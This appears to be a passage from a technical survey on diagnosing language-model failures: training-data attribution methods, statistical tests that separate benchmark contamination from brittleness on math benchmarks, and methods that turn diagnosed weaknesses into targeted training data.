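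Here φ(x) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the input under study and of training example i, Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to example i's correct label. The formula resembles the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. Training examples that the model classifies correctly with high confidence get scores near zero.

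| Method | What it requires | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | One trained model and an approximation to its Hessian | About ten minutes per input for BERT and 10,000 training examples |
| TRAK | Up to about 100 models and their gradients | On average less than a hundredth of the cost of datamodels |
| Datamodels | A new model for each of many random subsets | 300,000 models for CIFAR-10 |

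To test an attribution method, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each half and measured the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual outputs. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1. On CIFAR-10, TRAK with 100 models reached about 0.36, so even a fairly good method gives only a rough ranking. They also compared individual scores with those from datamodels and found a correlation of 0.26 for TRAK and 0.03 for influence functions.

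This doesn't necessarily contradict Han and colleagues' result for BERT. They deleted a tenth of the data at a time, and a method too noisy to rank single examples may still find a large group containing many of the right ones.

### Comparing the suspects with similar and random examples

If deleting the top-ranked examples changes a prediction, the researcher needs to know whether other deletions would have done the same. Deleting random examples controls for the smaller training set. Deleting the examples most similar to the failed input shows whether a simple text search would have worked as well.

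Park and colleagues made such a comparison with mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on short texts that state facts, and selected 50 questions that it answered correctly afterward. They then removed some of the texts and fine-tuned it again:

| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those with the highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Those most similar to the questions, by keyword search | 10% |
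| Those labeled as stating the facts | 12% |

Removing the texts that stated the facts had surprisingly little effect. Some labels may be wrong, but Park and colleagues suggest that the model can also combine facts from different texts. It could infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text saying the pyramid is in Giza and another saying Giza is in Egypt. Or it could learn a pattern, such as calling someone from Korea "Korean" after being trained on a text that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian".

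Keyword search was much better than TRAK at finding texts that state a given fact, but worse at finding the texts the model had learned the fact from. A researcher who searches the training data for text that resembles a failure may therefore find a convincing explanation that is wrong.

Researchers can also plant the cause of a failure in the training data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes training examples with false facts, such as Canada instead of Italy as the origin of the cheese caciocavallo. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered fact and retraining reduced false answers more when attribution methods ranked the examples than when simpler baselines did. This is a clean test but a favorable one, because a planted fact depends on a few examples that state it directly.

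### Behaviors of language models

Broader behaviors have been harder to trace. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples using influence functions and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained from the same starting model with the examples in the same order.

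Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to encourage or discourage abstention had large effects in the intended direction, larger than rewriting those of random examples did.

The researchers found the same contrast in how one of the models refuses harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behavior. The influential examples are those the method predicted would most encourage refusal. With the data unchanged, the model scored 0.841.

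| Change to the fine-tuning data | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. The attribution therefore failed the usual retraining check. Rewriting the examples worked because they then taught the model something new, so its success doesn't show that the original answers caused the behavior. Luo and colleagues also distinguish an example's original effect from how useful it is to change that example. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue more generally that removing, reweighting and replacing data are different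 changes, so evidence about one does not establish the effect of another.

Matlin and colleagues also describe a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) that traced toxic language to pretraining data. The model had 160 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

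One problem was that the scores applied to whole documents. Toxic passages raised some documents' scores, but so did common function words and unusual words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore corrected for these words and discouraged the model from learning a selected 2% of the tokens. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion parameters. Their original failure therefore came at least partly from working with whole documents instead of tokens. Matlin and colleagues note that all of these models trained on the same collection of text, so the finding may not carry over to other data.

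Researchers don't have access to the pretraining data for many models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) investigates why fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It identifies documents that strongly activate internal features linked to this behavior, but the documents come from an open dataset used in place of the models' undisclosed training data. The study also did not test what happens when such documents are removed or added during training. Its results suggest what kind of text might be responsible but don't show that this text caused the behavior.

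### Shared causes and missing examples

An attribution can miss a cause that many examples share. If 50 training pairs teach the same shortcut, deleting one changes little because the other 49 remain. Each pair may get a score near zero even though the group causes the failure. Adding up the scores doesn't solve this, since the effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects.

This could explain why Luo and colleagues' deletions had so little effect, but so could errors in the influence estimates. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to find out whether a failed prediction comes from a bad estimate or a wrong idea about the data.

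Attribution is most useful when the training examples are faulty, because correcting wrong labels removes the cause of the failure. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails in order of each one's estimated influence on its own loss uncovered the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. Dataset cartography can also flag wrong labels.

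A failure caused by missing data, however, does not come from any example in the training set. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

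For one of these children, the four remaining training examples were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The scores were highest for the right group, but all four records were accurate. The error came from the 20 missing records, which could not be scored. Deleting the three children who had returned might correct some predictions, but would leave only one child in the training data.

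The failures on HANS present a similar problem. Most of the training pairs that encourage the overlap shortcut have correct labels and are useful for the original task, and the successful repairs added counterexamples. Influence scores can still suggest what to add. The one remaining child who had not returned to hospital had a strongly helpful score, which indicated the kind of record the model needed. But if the training data contains no helpful examples, the ranking can't show what is missing, and researchers have to compare the data with what the task requires.

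## Perturbation failures in language models with undisclosed training data

The companies behind most leading language models do not publish their training data. Outside researchers therefore can't count the counterexamples to a shortcut, delete suspicious examples and retrain, or check whether the data contained enough evidence for a model to learn a skill. They also can't be sure that the original test set was held out of training. Copies of public benchmarks are common on the web, so a model's training data may include the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination.

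Contamination can produce a performance gap by inflating the original score. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem and has memorized the answers to a third of the test questions it can't solve. It will score 80% on the original test and 70% on fresh versions of the same questions. This 10-point gap appears even though the fresh versions are no harder and require no additional skills.

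*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on the test questions themselves from task contamination, in which the model has trained on many other problems from the same benchmark. A model that has seen three school math problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern. Small edits to test questions can expose remembered answers, but they are much less likely to expose heavy practice, because that practice helps with the edited questions too.

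### Two edits with opposite predictions

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school math questions that OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, all solvable with the four basic arithmetic operations. In one of them, Jack has a stack of six books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the solver has to find the average number of pages per book, which is 160.

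Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, edited this question in two ways. The reworded version is about Maria's pile of "tomes" and keeps all the numbers. The renumbered version is about Emily's notebooks and changes the numbers to 15 inches, 90 pages and five notebooks. The two edits should affect recall and reasoning differently:

| Edit | Correct answer | If the model recalls the answer | If the model works it out |
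|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 160 | It may not recognize the question | 160 |
| Renumbered | 270 | 160 | 270 |

The old answer to a renumbered question is the most specific sign of recall, because a calculation with the new numbers is unlikely to produce it. Other results have several possible causes:

- **A drop after rewording** can occur because the new text is ambiguous, leaves out a fact or requires an extra step.
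- **A drop after renumbering** can come from harder arithmetic. Some edits also happen to leave the answer unchanged, so the old answer is still right.
- **No drop after rewording** doesn't rule out recall, because a model may have linked the answer to the content of the question instead of its exact words.
- **No drop after either edit** can mean that the model remembers the answer but can also solve the problem, or that it trained on similar edits.

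### Testing whether a drop is real

Each original question and its edited version form a pair. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the model gets only the original right, and c the number in which it gets only the edited version right. The paired accuracy difference is

d = (b − c) ÷ n

If the edit makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test checks this using only the pairs in which the two results differ:

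z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here are two invented models, each tested on 500 pairs:

| Model | Original | Edited | b | c | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 76% | 40 | 20 | 4 points | 2.58 |
| B | 80% | 76% | 90 | 70 | 4 points | 1.58 |

Both models lose 4 points, but only Model A's loss is statistically significant. Model B's result changes on 160 pairs, and with that many changes, 20 more losses than gains could easily occur by chance.

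Even Model A's loss doesn't show whether the cause is contamination. To find out, a tester can write new questions of equal difficulty, which the model cannot have seen, and renumber them in the same way. Recall can't help with the new questions, so any loss there must have another cause, and the tester can subtract it:

excess drop = (drop on the old questions) − (drop on the new questions)

Suppose Model A scores 77% on 500 new questions and 76% after renumbering, with b = 30 and c = 25. The excess drop on the old questions is then 4 − 1 = 3 points. Each drop has a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n, which is 1.54 points for the old questions and 1.48 for the new ones. The standard error of the excess is √(1.54² + 1.48²) = 2.14 points. The excess is only 1.4 standard errors, so the result is compatible with no contamination, even though renumbering the old questions caused a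 significant drop. With 2,000 questions of each kind, the standard error would be about half as large, and an excess of 3 points would be significant.

### New questions of equal difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of new questions modelled on GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. A second group then solved the questions without seeing the answers, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two answers differed. After a further review, they selected questions whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 of the 2,108 questions written.

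The new GSM1k questions seem to be no harder than the old GSM8K ones. When 19 other annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k question in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K questions in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k questions in the same amount of time.

The most affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new questions, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80%, the difference between two sets of this size has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points for a single model but not a drop of 8.

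A drop in accuracy on new questions doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model considered the GSM8K test text, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. These probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop (the paper's abstract calls the figure r², but its analysis treats it as the correlation itself). The relationship is fairly weak and has clear exceptions. Two versions of Mixtral had the lowest and highest text probabilities of all the models but similar drops. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K questions in their training data, yet those models showed hardly any drop.

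Zhang and colleagues suggest two other possible causes of inflated benchmark scores. Developers may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on it. In either case the score overstates how well the model does on new questions, even if the training data didn't include the test questions.

They also argue that the affected models do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developers probably did not clean the data for that model alone. The researchers therefore think a capable enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

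### One hundred questions in fifty versions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

Scores varied considerably between the 50 sets, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores varied less when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range, which Mirzadeh and colleagues consider a possible sign of contamination. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8b, the average drop was negligible.

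Sampling error can explain much of the variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. If some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard, the spread is smaller, but gaps of 12 or 15 points are still unsurprising.

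This does not fully answer Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument that a student who understands a problem should solve every version of it. A model that always solved 80 of the 100 templates and never solved the other 20 would score exactly 80 each time, so the variation in scores shows that the models solve some versions of a problem and fail others. But occasional arithmetic slips would also make the scores vary, so the variation is weak evidence that the models cannot reason.

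The result for 21 of 25 models is also weaker than it looks, because all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand if the models were independent. But if the original questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the generated versions, most models would do better on them. To address this, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original range, and they report that the models' arithmetic remains accurate across the numbers used.

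Another experiment made the questions longer. One original question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One longer version adds a third rate, and another also adds a discount for large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition, by more each time. The researchers see this as support for their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. But longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake, and an extra clause can add more than one step, so the experiment can't separate poor reasoning from ordinary difficulty.

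### The smaller kiwis

The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds an irrelevant clause to each question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time, also did considerably worse.

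This looks like brittleness, where a change that shouldn't matter alters the model's answer. Contamination can't explain why a model would subtract the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that nearly every number in the models' training problems was needed for the solution, which would be a dataset weakness. Some readers may also wonder whether the clause hints that small fruit doesn't count. Human scores on the same questions would show how much of the drop comes from this ambiguity, as they did for Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

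The researchers also tried a weak form of inoculation. They put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, so that the model only had to repeat the method with new numbers. Several models' scores hardly changed, although some models that were worse at ordinary questions improved a lot. Eight solved questions that did contain irrelevant clauses didn't help either of the two models whose results the researchers describe. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so these results don't show that fine-tuning would fail.

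### Edits that change the method

*GSM-Symbolic* mostly keeps the solution method the same. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) takes the hardest problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, and changes each in two ways. A simple perturbation can still be solved with the original method, while a hard perturbation changes little of the text but makes that method fail, so the problem requires a different and more difficult one.

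Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3. Dividing 100 by 3 and rounding down gives the answer, 33. A simple perturbation replaces 3 with 7, and the same method gives 14. A hard perturbation asks how many are divisible by 3 but not by 7. The old method would still give 33, but the correct answer is 29, because four of those 33 numbers (21, 42, 63 and 84) are also divisible by 7.

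A model that has memorized a method should pass the simple version and fail the hard one. But so should a model that reasons but isn't good enough for the harder problem. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the hard perturbations make the problems somewhat more complex. The wrong answers can help separate the two explanations. If a model often answers 33, the result of the old method, it is probably applying that method without accounting for the change. If its wrong answers are scattered, difficulty is the more likely cause.

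### Answers without reasoning

The results for GSM1k and *GSM-Symbolic* describe models of 2024. Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and Lan and colleagues argue that this hides contamination, because a model that can solve the edited question shows no drop even if it remembers the original. Their test therefore prevents the model from reasoning in writing:

1. One language model rewords and renumbers each question, keeping the logic and the approximate size of the numbers. Two others check the new solution, and the question stays only if both accept it.
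2. The tested model has to answer at once. With an open model, the researchers begin its reply with words that introduce the final answer. With a closed model, they can only instruct it to give nothing else.
3. They compare the scores on the original and renumbered questions, using McNemar's test for accuracy and random resampling for the probabilities that open models assign to the correct answer.

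They began with two 7-billion-parameter models whose developers had reported training them on the GSM8K and MATH training questions. The test should therefore detect those questions, but not the ones in GSM1k, which appeared too late to be in the training data.

| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | Renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training questions | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
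| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training questions | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training questions | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | | 22.2% |

Changing the numbers caused a large drop in performance only on the questions the models had trained on. Five students, with one judging each pair, rated 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs as equally difficult. But numbers that are equally easy on paper may not be equally easy without written steps. GSM1k is a better control than these ratings because the same editing procedure caused no significant drop there.

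The reworded questions are a problem for the simple logic of paired edits. Their names, objects and wording had changed, but the models in the first three rows still kept 57% to 70% of their advantage over the renumbered version. Models can evidently still rely on recall when a question is reworded, so a model that passes a rewording test may still be contaminated.

When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning, the difference disappeared, with scores of 95.8% on the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% on the renumbered ones. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning masks memorization. Memorization also seems to have barely inflated the score, because the model did just as well on questions it could not have memorized. A test can therefore detect contamination even when a model's reported score is a fair measure of its ability.

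### Older and newer commercial models

Lan and colleagues then applied the test to commercial models, again without written reasoning:

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Renumbered | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.0% | 32.9% | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.6% | 37.6% | 0.549 |

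The evidence that GPT-4o's training data was contaminated is moderate for GSM8K and stronger for MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems. GPT-5.1 shows no significant drop, but this doesn't prove that its training data was clean, and the researchers don't claim it was. These results may not apply to the stronger models OpenAI has since released.

Contamination confidence is easy to misread as the probability of contamination. It comes from the p-value of a one-sided test, which is the chance of a drop at least this large without contamination. For p below about 0.37:

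BF = 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p)

contamination confidence = BF ÷ (BF + 1)

BF is an upper limit on how strongly the data favor contamination. The second formula assumes that contamination was 50% likely before the test. For the invented Model A, p is 0.0049, BF is 14.1 and the confidence is 0.93. If contamination had been only 10% likely beforehand, the same result would make it at most 61% likely.

The score also doesn't measure how severe the contamination is, though Lan and colleagues present it partly in those terms. When they tested one contaminated model on samples of different sizes, a gap of 10 points gave a confidence of 0.794 with 100 questions and 1.000 with 1,000. The score rose because there was more evidence, while the contamination stayed the same.

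### Both edits in eleven languages

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to find out how some models can answer math questions without written reasoning. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K questions in English and ten other languages. They edited only the questions that a model had answered correctly without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts.

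These are the results for the largest model in three of the languages. The first two columns show the share of renumbered questions where the model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts, and the last two show the share of reworded questions it got right at least once.

| Language | Old answer, no reasoning | Old answer, with reasoning | Reworded and right, no reasoning | Reworded and right, with reasoning |
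|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |
| Japanese | 47% | 26% | 85% | 98% |
| Swahili | 37% | 22% | 83% | 92% |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly recalculate. This is plausible, but how much they memorized is uncertain. The old answer was still correct for about 10% of the renumbered questions, so giving it there doesn't show memorization. A model could also produce the old answer by mistake in one of its ten attempts. If the chance of this were 3% on each attempt, it would happen at least once 26% of the time.

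The way the researchers selected questions also affects the rewording results. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. The model probably answered some of the selected questions correctly by luck, and could miss them on a second try even without any edit. Rerunning the unedited questions would show how much of the drop from 100% to 81% comes from the new wording. The high scores on reworded questions don't rule out recall either, since the models Lan and colleagues tested kept much of their advantage after rewording.

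### Rewording with few questions

The same uncertainty is larger in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, in which Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question, an ordinary paraphrase and an indirect version that replaced names with descriptions. For example, "Abraham Lincoln" might become "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions, which is 7.0 points below the originals.

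Reddy and Karmakar attribute the drop to familiarity with the original wording and emphasize the 19.8-point drops in law and ethics. But they used only 100 questions from six subjects, about 17 per subject, so a 19.8-point drop is only three or four questions per model. The overall drop is also uncertain. If a model lost 16 questions and gained 9, its score would drop 7 points, but z would be only 1.4. Averaging over six models only partly reduces the uncertainty, because they all answered the same questions.

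The two sets of averages are also inconsistent. Accuracy drops by 7.0 points when averaged over models but by 11.5 points when averaged over subjects, because the original accuracy is 61.5% in the first set and 66.0% in the second. The two sets should nearly match, since each subject has about the same number of questions.

The indirect versions also require the model to work out who or what the description refers to. The study reports no check that GPT-4o's versions kept the correct answer or were equally difficult. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, while four of the other five models scored lower. Its own wording may have been easier for it to process.

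Reddy and Karmakar cite two other experiments to support their conclusion. In the first, web searches found close matches, together with the correct answer, for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. This shows that the questions were available online, but not that any model trained on them. In the second, models had to fill in a word removed from a question or from one of its wrong options, and 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization. Reddy and Karmakar compared these results with random guessing, but a good language model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so newly written questions would be a fairer baseline.

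DeepSeek-R1's results are also odd. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, not much better than guessing among four options, and restored none of the missing words exactly. Reddy and Karmakar explain this as a form of memorization that keeps the meaning but not the words. A fault in reading the model's answers could explain both results more simply.

### When a drop supports a diagnosis

The most informative design is to change the numbers in both the original questions and new questions of equal difficulty, test the model with and without written reasoning, and record whether its wrong answers match the answers to the unaltered versions.

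| Result | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| Renumbering hurts on the old questions but not on the new ones, and the model often gives the old answer | Contamination |
| The same, but the drop disappears with written reasoning | Contamination that probably does little to inflate the normal score |
| Renumbering hurts equally on old and new questions, and people find the edited versions no harder | Brittleness |
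| Irrelevant clauses lower the model's score much more than people's | Brittleness |
| The score is lower on new questions of equal difficulty, but there is no other evidence | The original score is inflated, perhaps by contamination or by tuning to the benchmark |
| The score drops on edits that may be harder or ambiguous | Neither can be concluded |
| The drop is within sampling error | Neither can be concluded |

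Contamination and brittleness can also occur together. If renumbering lowers a model's score by 10 points on the old questions and 4 on the new ones, about 6 points of the 10-point drop may come from contamination and 4 from brittleness, provided the two sets are equally difficult and large enough. Faulty test items can complicate either diagnosis, as with the nearly impossible coding tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

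Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's score barely drops on renumbered questions. Lan and colleagues consider a model clean if it does equally well on the original and renumbered questions, even if it was trained on many similar problems, because in their view it has learned something general. Nwadike and colleagues argue that heavy training on one kind of problem can produce correct answers without the step-by-step search that they call reasoning. Scores on renumbered school math can't settle this disagreement, because both views predict a high score.

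Nwadike and colleagues propose examining the written reasoning too, starting with whether each step is correct. A tester can also alter a step that should affect the answer, such as by changing the total number of pages in Jack's books from 960 to 900, and let the model continue. If the answer changes from 160 to 150, the written steps probably contribute to it. If the answer stays at 160, the model may have corrected the error, or its answer may never have depended on the written steps.

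## Turning diagnosed weaknesses into new training data

Developers who can retrain a model can also use its failures to decide what to teach it next. The work runs in a loop:

1. Test the model and collect its failures.
2. Group the failures and name the weakness that each group shares.
3. Write or generate new training examples for the weakest groups.
4. Train the model on them.
5. Retest it on new examples of the same kind and on other tasks.

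Inoculation and attribution look for the cause of a failure, whereas the loop aims for a better model.

A higher score in step 5 doesn't show that the diagnosis helped, because almost any relevant training data may improve a model. The decisive control is a second copy of the model, trained on an equal amount of data chosen without the diagnosis:

benefit of the diagnosis = score after diagnosed examples − score after random examples

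Suppose a model scores 60% at first, 66% after training on 1,000 random examples, and 68% after training instead on 1,000 examples that target its diagnosed weaknesses. The targeted training raised the score by 8 points, but the diagnosis accounts for only 2 of them. For a fair comparison, the two sets of examples also need to come from the same source and have the same answer format, and the model needs to be trained on both with the same settings.

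### Examples written to fool a model

The simplest version of the loop skips step 2. In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that make a model fail, and the model answers each one as they work. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. Other people checked the successful attempts. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues built a public website for this kind of data collection and described it in *Dynabench* (2021).

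Training on examples written to fool a model may only teach a model to handle examples of that kind. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources, possibly because people trying to fool a model write too few ordinary questions.

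More rounds of data collection may help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected 20 rounds of NLI examples, some written to fool a model and others written without one. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on the others. But the study used only a small set of passages, and it is much easier to cover most possible failures there than in a whole language.

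### Grouping failures by skill or by grading criterion

*EvalTree* (2025), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, diagnoses which skills a model is weak in. A language model describes the skill that each test question requires, and a program groups similar descriptions into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. Developers then generate training data for the branches where their model scores badly. Zeng and colleagues reported that this improved models more than other ways of choosing the data.

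A model can fail similar questions for different reasons. Even on one math problem, it might choose the wrong equation, make an arithmetic mistake or leave out the units. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups grading criteria instead of whole questions. It starts with 1,161 finance and legal questions, whose answers are graded against a total of 20,443 criteria. One such criterion is whether the answer identifies the right cash-flow figure before calculating a ratio.

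CRAFT uses a language model to turn each criterion into a short description of a skill, then arranges the descriptions in a tree. Another model judges whether the tested model's answers meet each criterion. CRAFT then searches the tree from the top for groups with low pass rates and more than 30 criteria. When it picks a group, it excludes the groups above and below that one so that no weakness counts twice. It generates 40 questions for each weak group, and a stronger model writes the answers.

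Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree and with examples generated from randomly chosen questions, aiming for 1,000 training examples each time. They tested the results on six finance and seven legal benchmarks:

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Legal: random | Legal: EvalTree | Legal: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
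| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT beat random data in all eight comparisons, by 3.1 points on average, though in four of them the lead was 1.4 points or less. EvalTree's average lead over random data was 0.7 points, and it did worse than random data three times. The benchmarks share no questions with the diagnostic data and use other formats, such as multiple choice, so CRAFT's advantage probably doesn't come from learning the format of the diagnostic test.

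The comparison leaves out the models' scores before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improved a model. The random condition also removes both the choice of weak groups and the tree, whose descriptions help the generator write focused questions. Generating examples in the same way for randomly chosen groups would isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

The researchers tested each trained model more than once but report no results from repeating the training. In a separate experiment, what seems to be the same CRAFT setup gave Qwen3-4B a legal average of 50.4 instead of 53.0. This 2.6-point difference is twice CRAFT's lead over EvalTree in that comparison.

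### Groups that look weak by chance

When developers pick the worst of many small groups, some will look weak only by chance. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% in each of 100 groups of 30 criteria. The measured pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30), or 8.9 points, so the worst group will typically score around 38%. On new criteria, that group would probably score close to 60% without any training, and the developers could mistake the rise for a real improvement.

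Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, guard against this by finding weak groups in one half of a benchmark and checking them in the other. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and recorded how five models scored on them. TIDE then divides the questions step by step. At each step, a language model proposes ten ways to sort them, based only on the questions and their correct answers. The program chooses among these proposals using the tested models' scores. For a single model, it measures how much a split reduces the variation within groups:

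gain = variance before the split − average variance after it, weighted by group size

Suppose a model answers 70% of 100 questions correctly, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Splitting the questions into two groups of 50, with 95% correct in one and 45% in the other, lowers the average variance to 0.1475, a gain of 0.0625. If the model answers 70% correctly in both groups, the gain is zero. With several models, TIDE also favors splits that reveal differences between the models, and it penalizes very uneven splits.

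The control chose at random among the same proposals. Models scored 13.6 points lower on the weak groups than on the whole benchmark when TIDE chose among the proposals, but only 1.5 points lower when the choice was random. The language model's ideas about skills were therefore not enough to locate weaknesses without the scores.

Chen and colleagues also tested EvalTree on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For three of the five models, its ranking of weak groups in one half correlated at only 0.10 to 0.35 with their ranking in the other half. For a fourth, the correlation was 0.80, and for the fifth, one weak group had no matching questions in the second half. TIDE's correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94. The low correlations for EvalTree might help explain why its training data did little better than random data in the CRAFT experiments. But Chen and colleagues did not train a model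 on TIDE's findings, so it is not yet known whether its more stable groups lead to better training data.

### Diagnosed and random examples compared

In *LegendBench* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues know more about each failure because they generate the test themselves. They use charts whose legends explain what the colors, markers or line styles mean. For each chart, they ask separate questions about four steps: reading the legend, matching an entry to the right line or bar, extracting a value, and reasoning about the result. They then group the failures by step.

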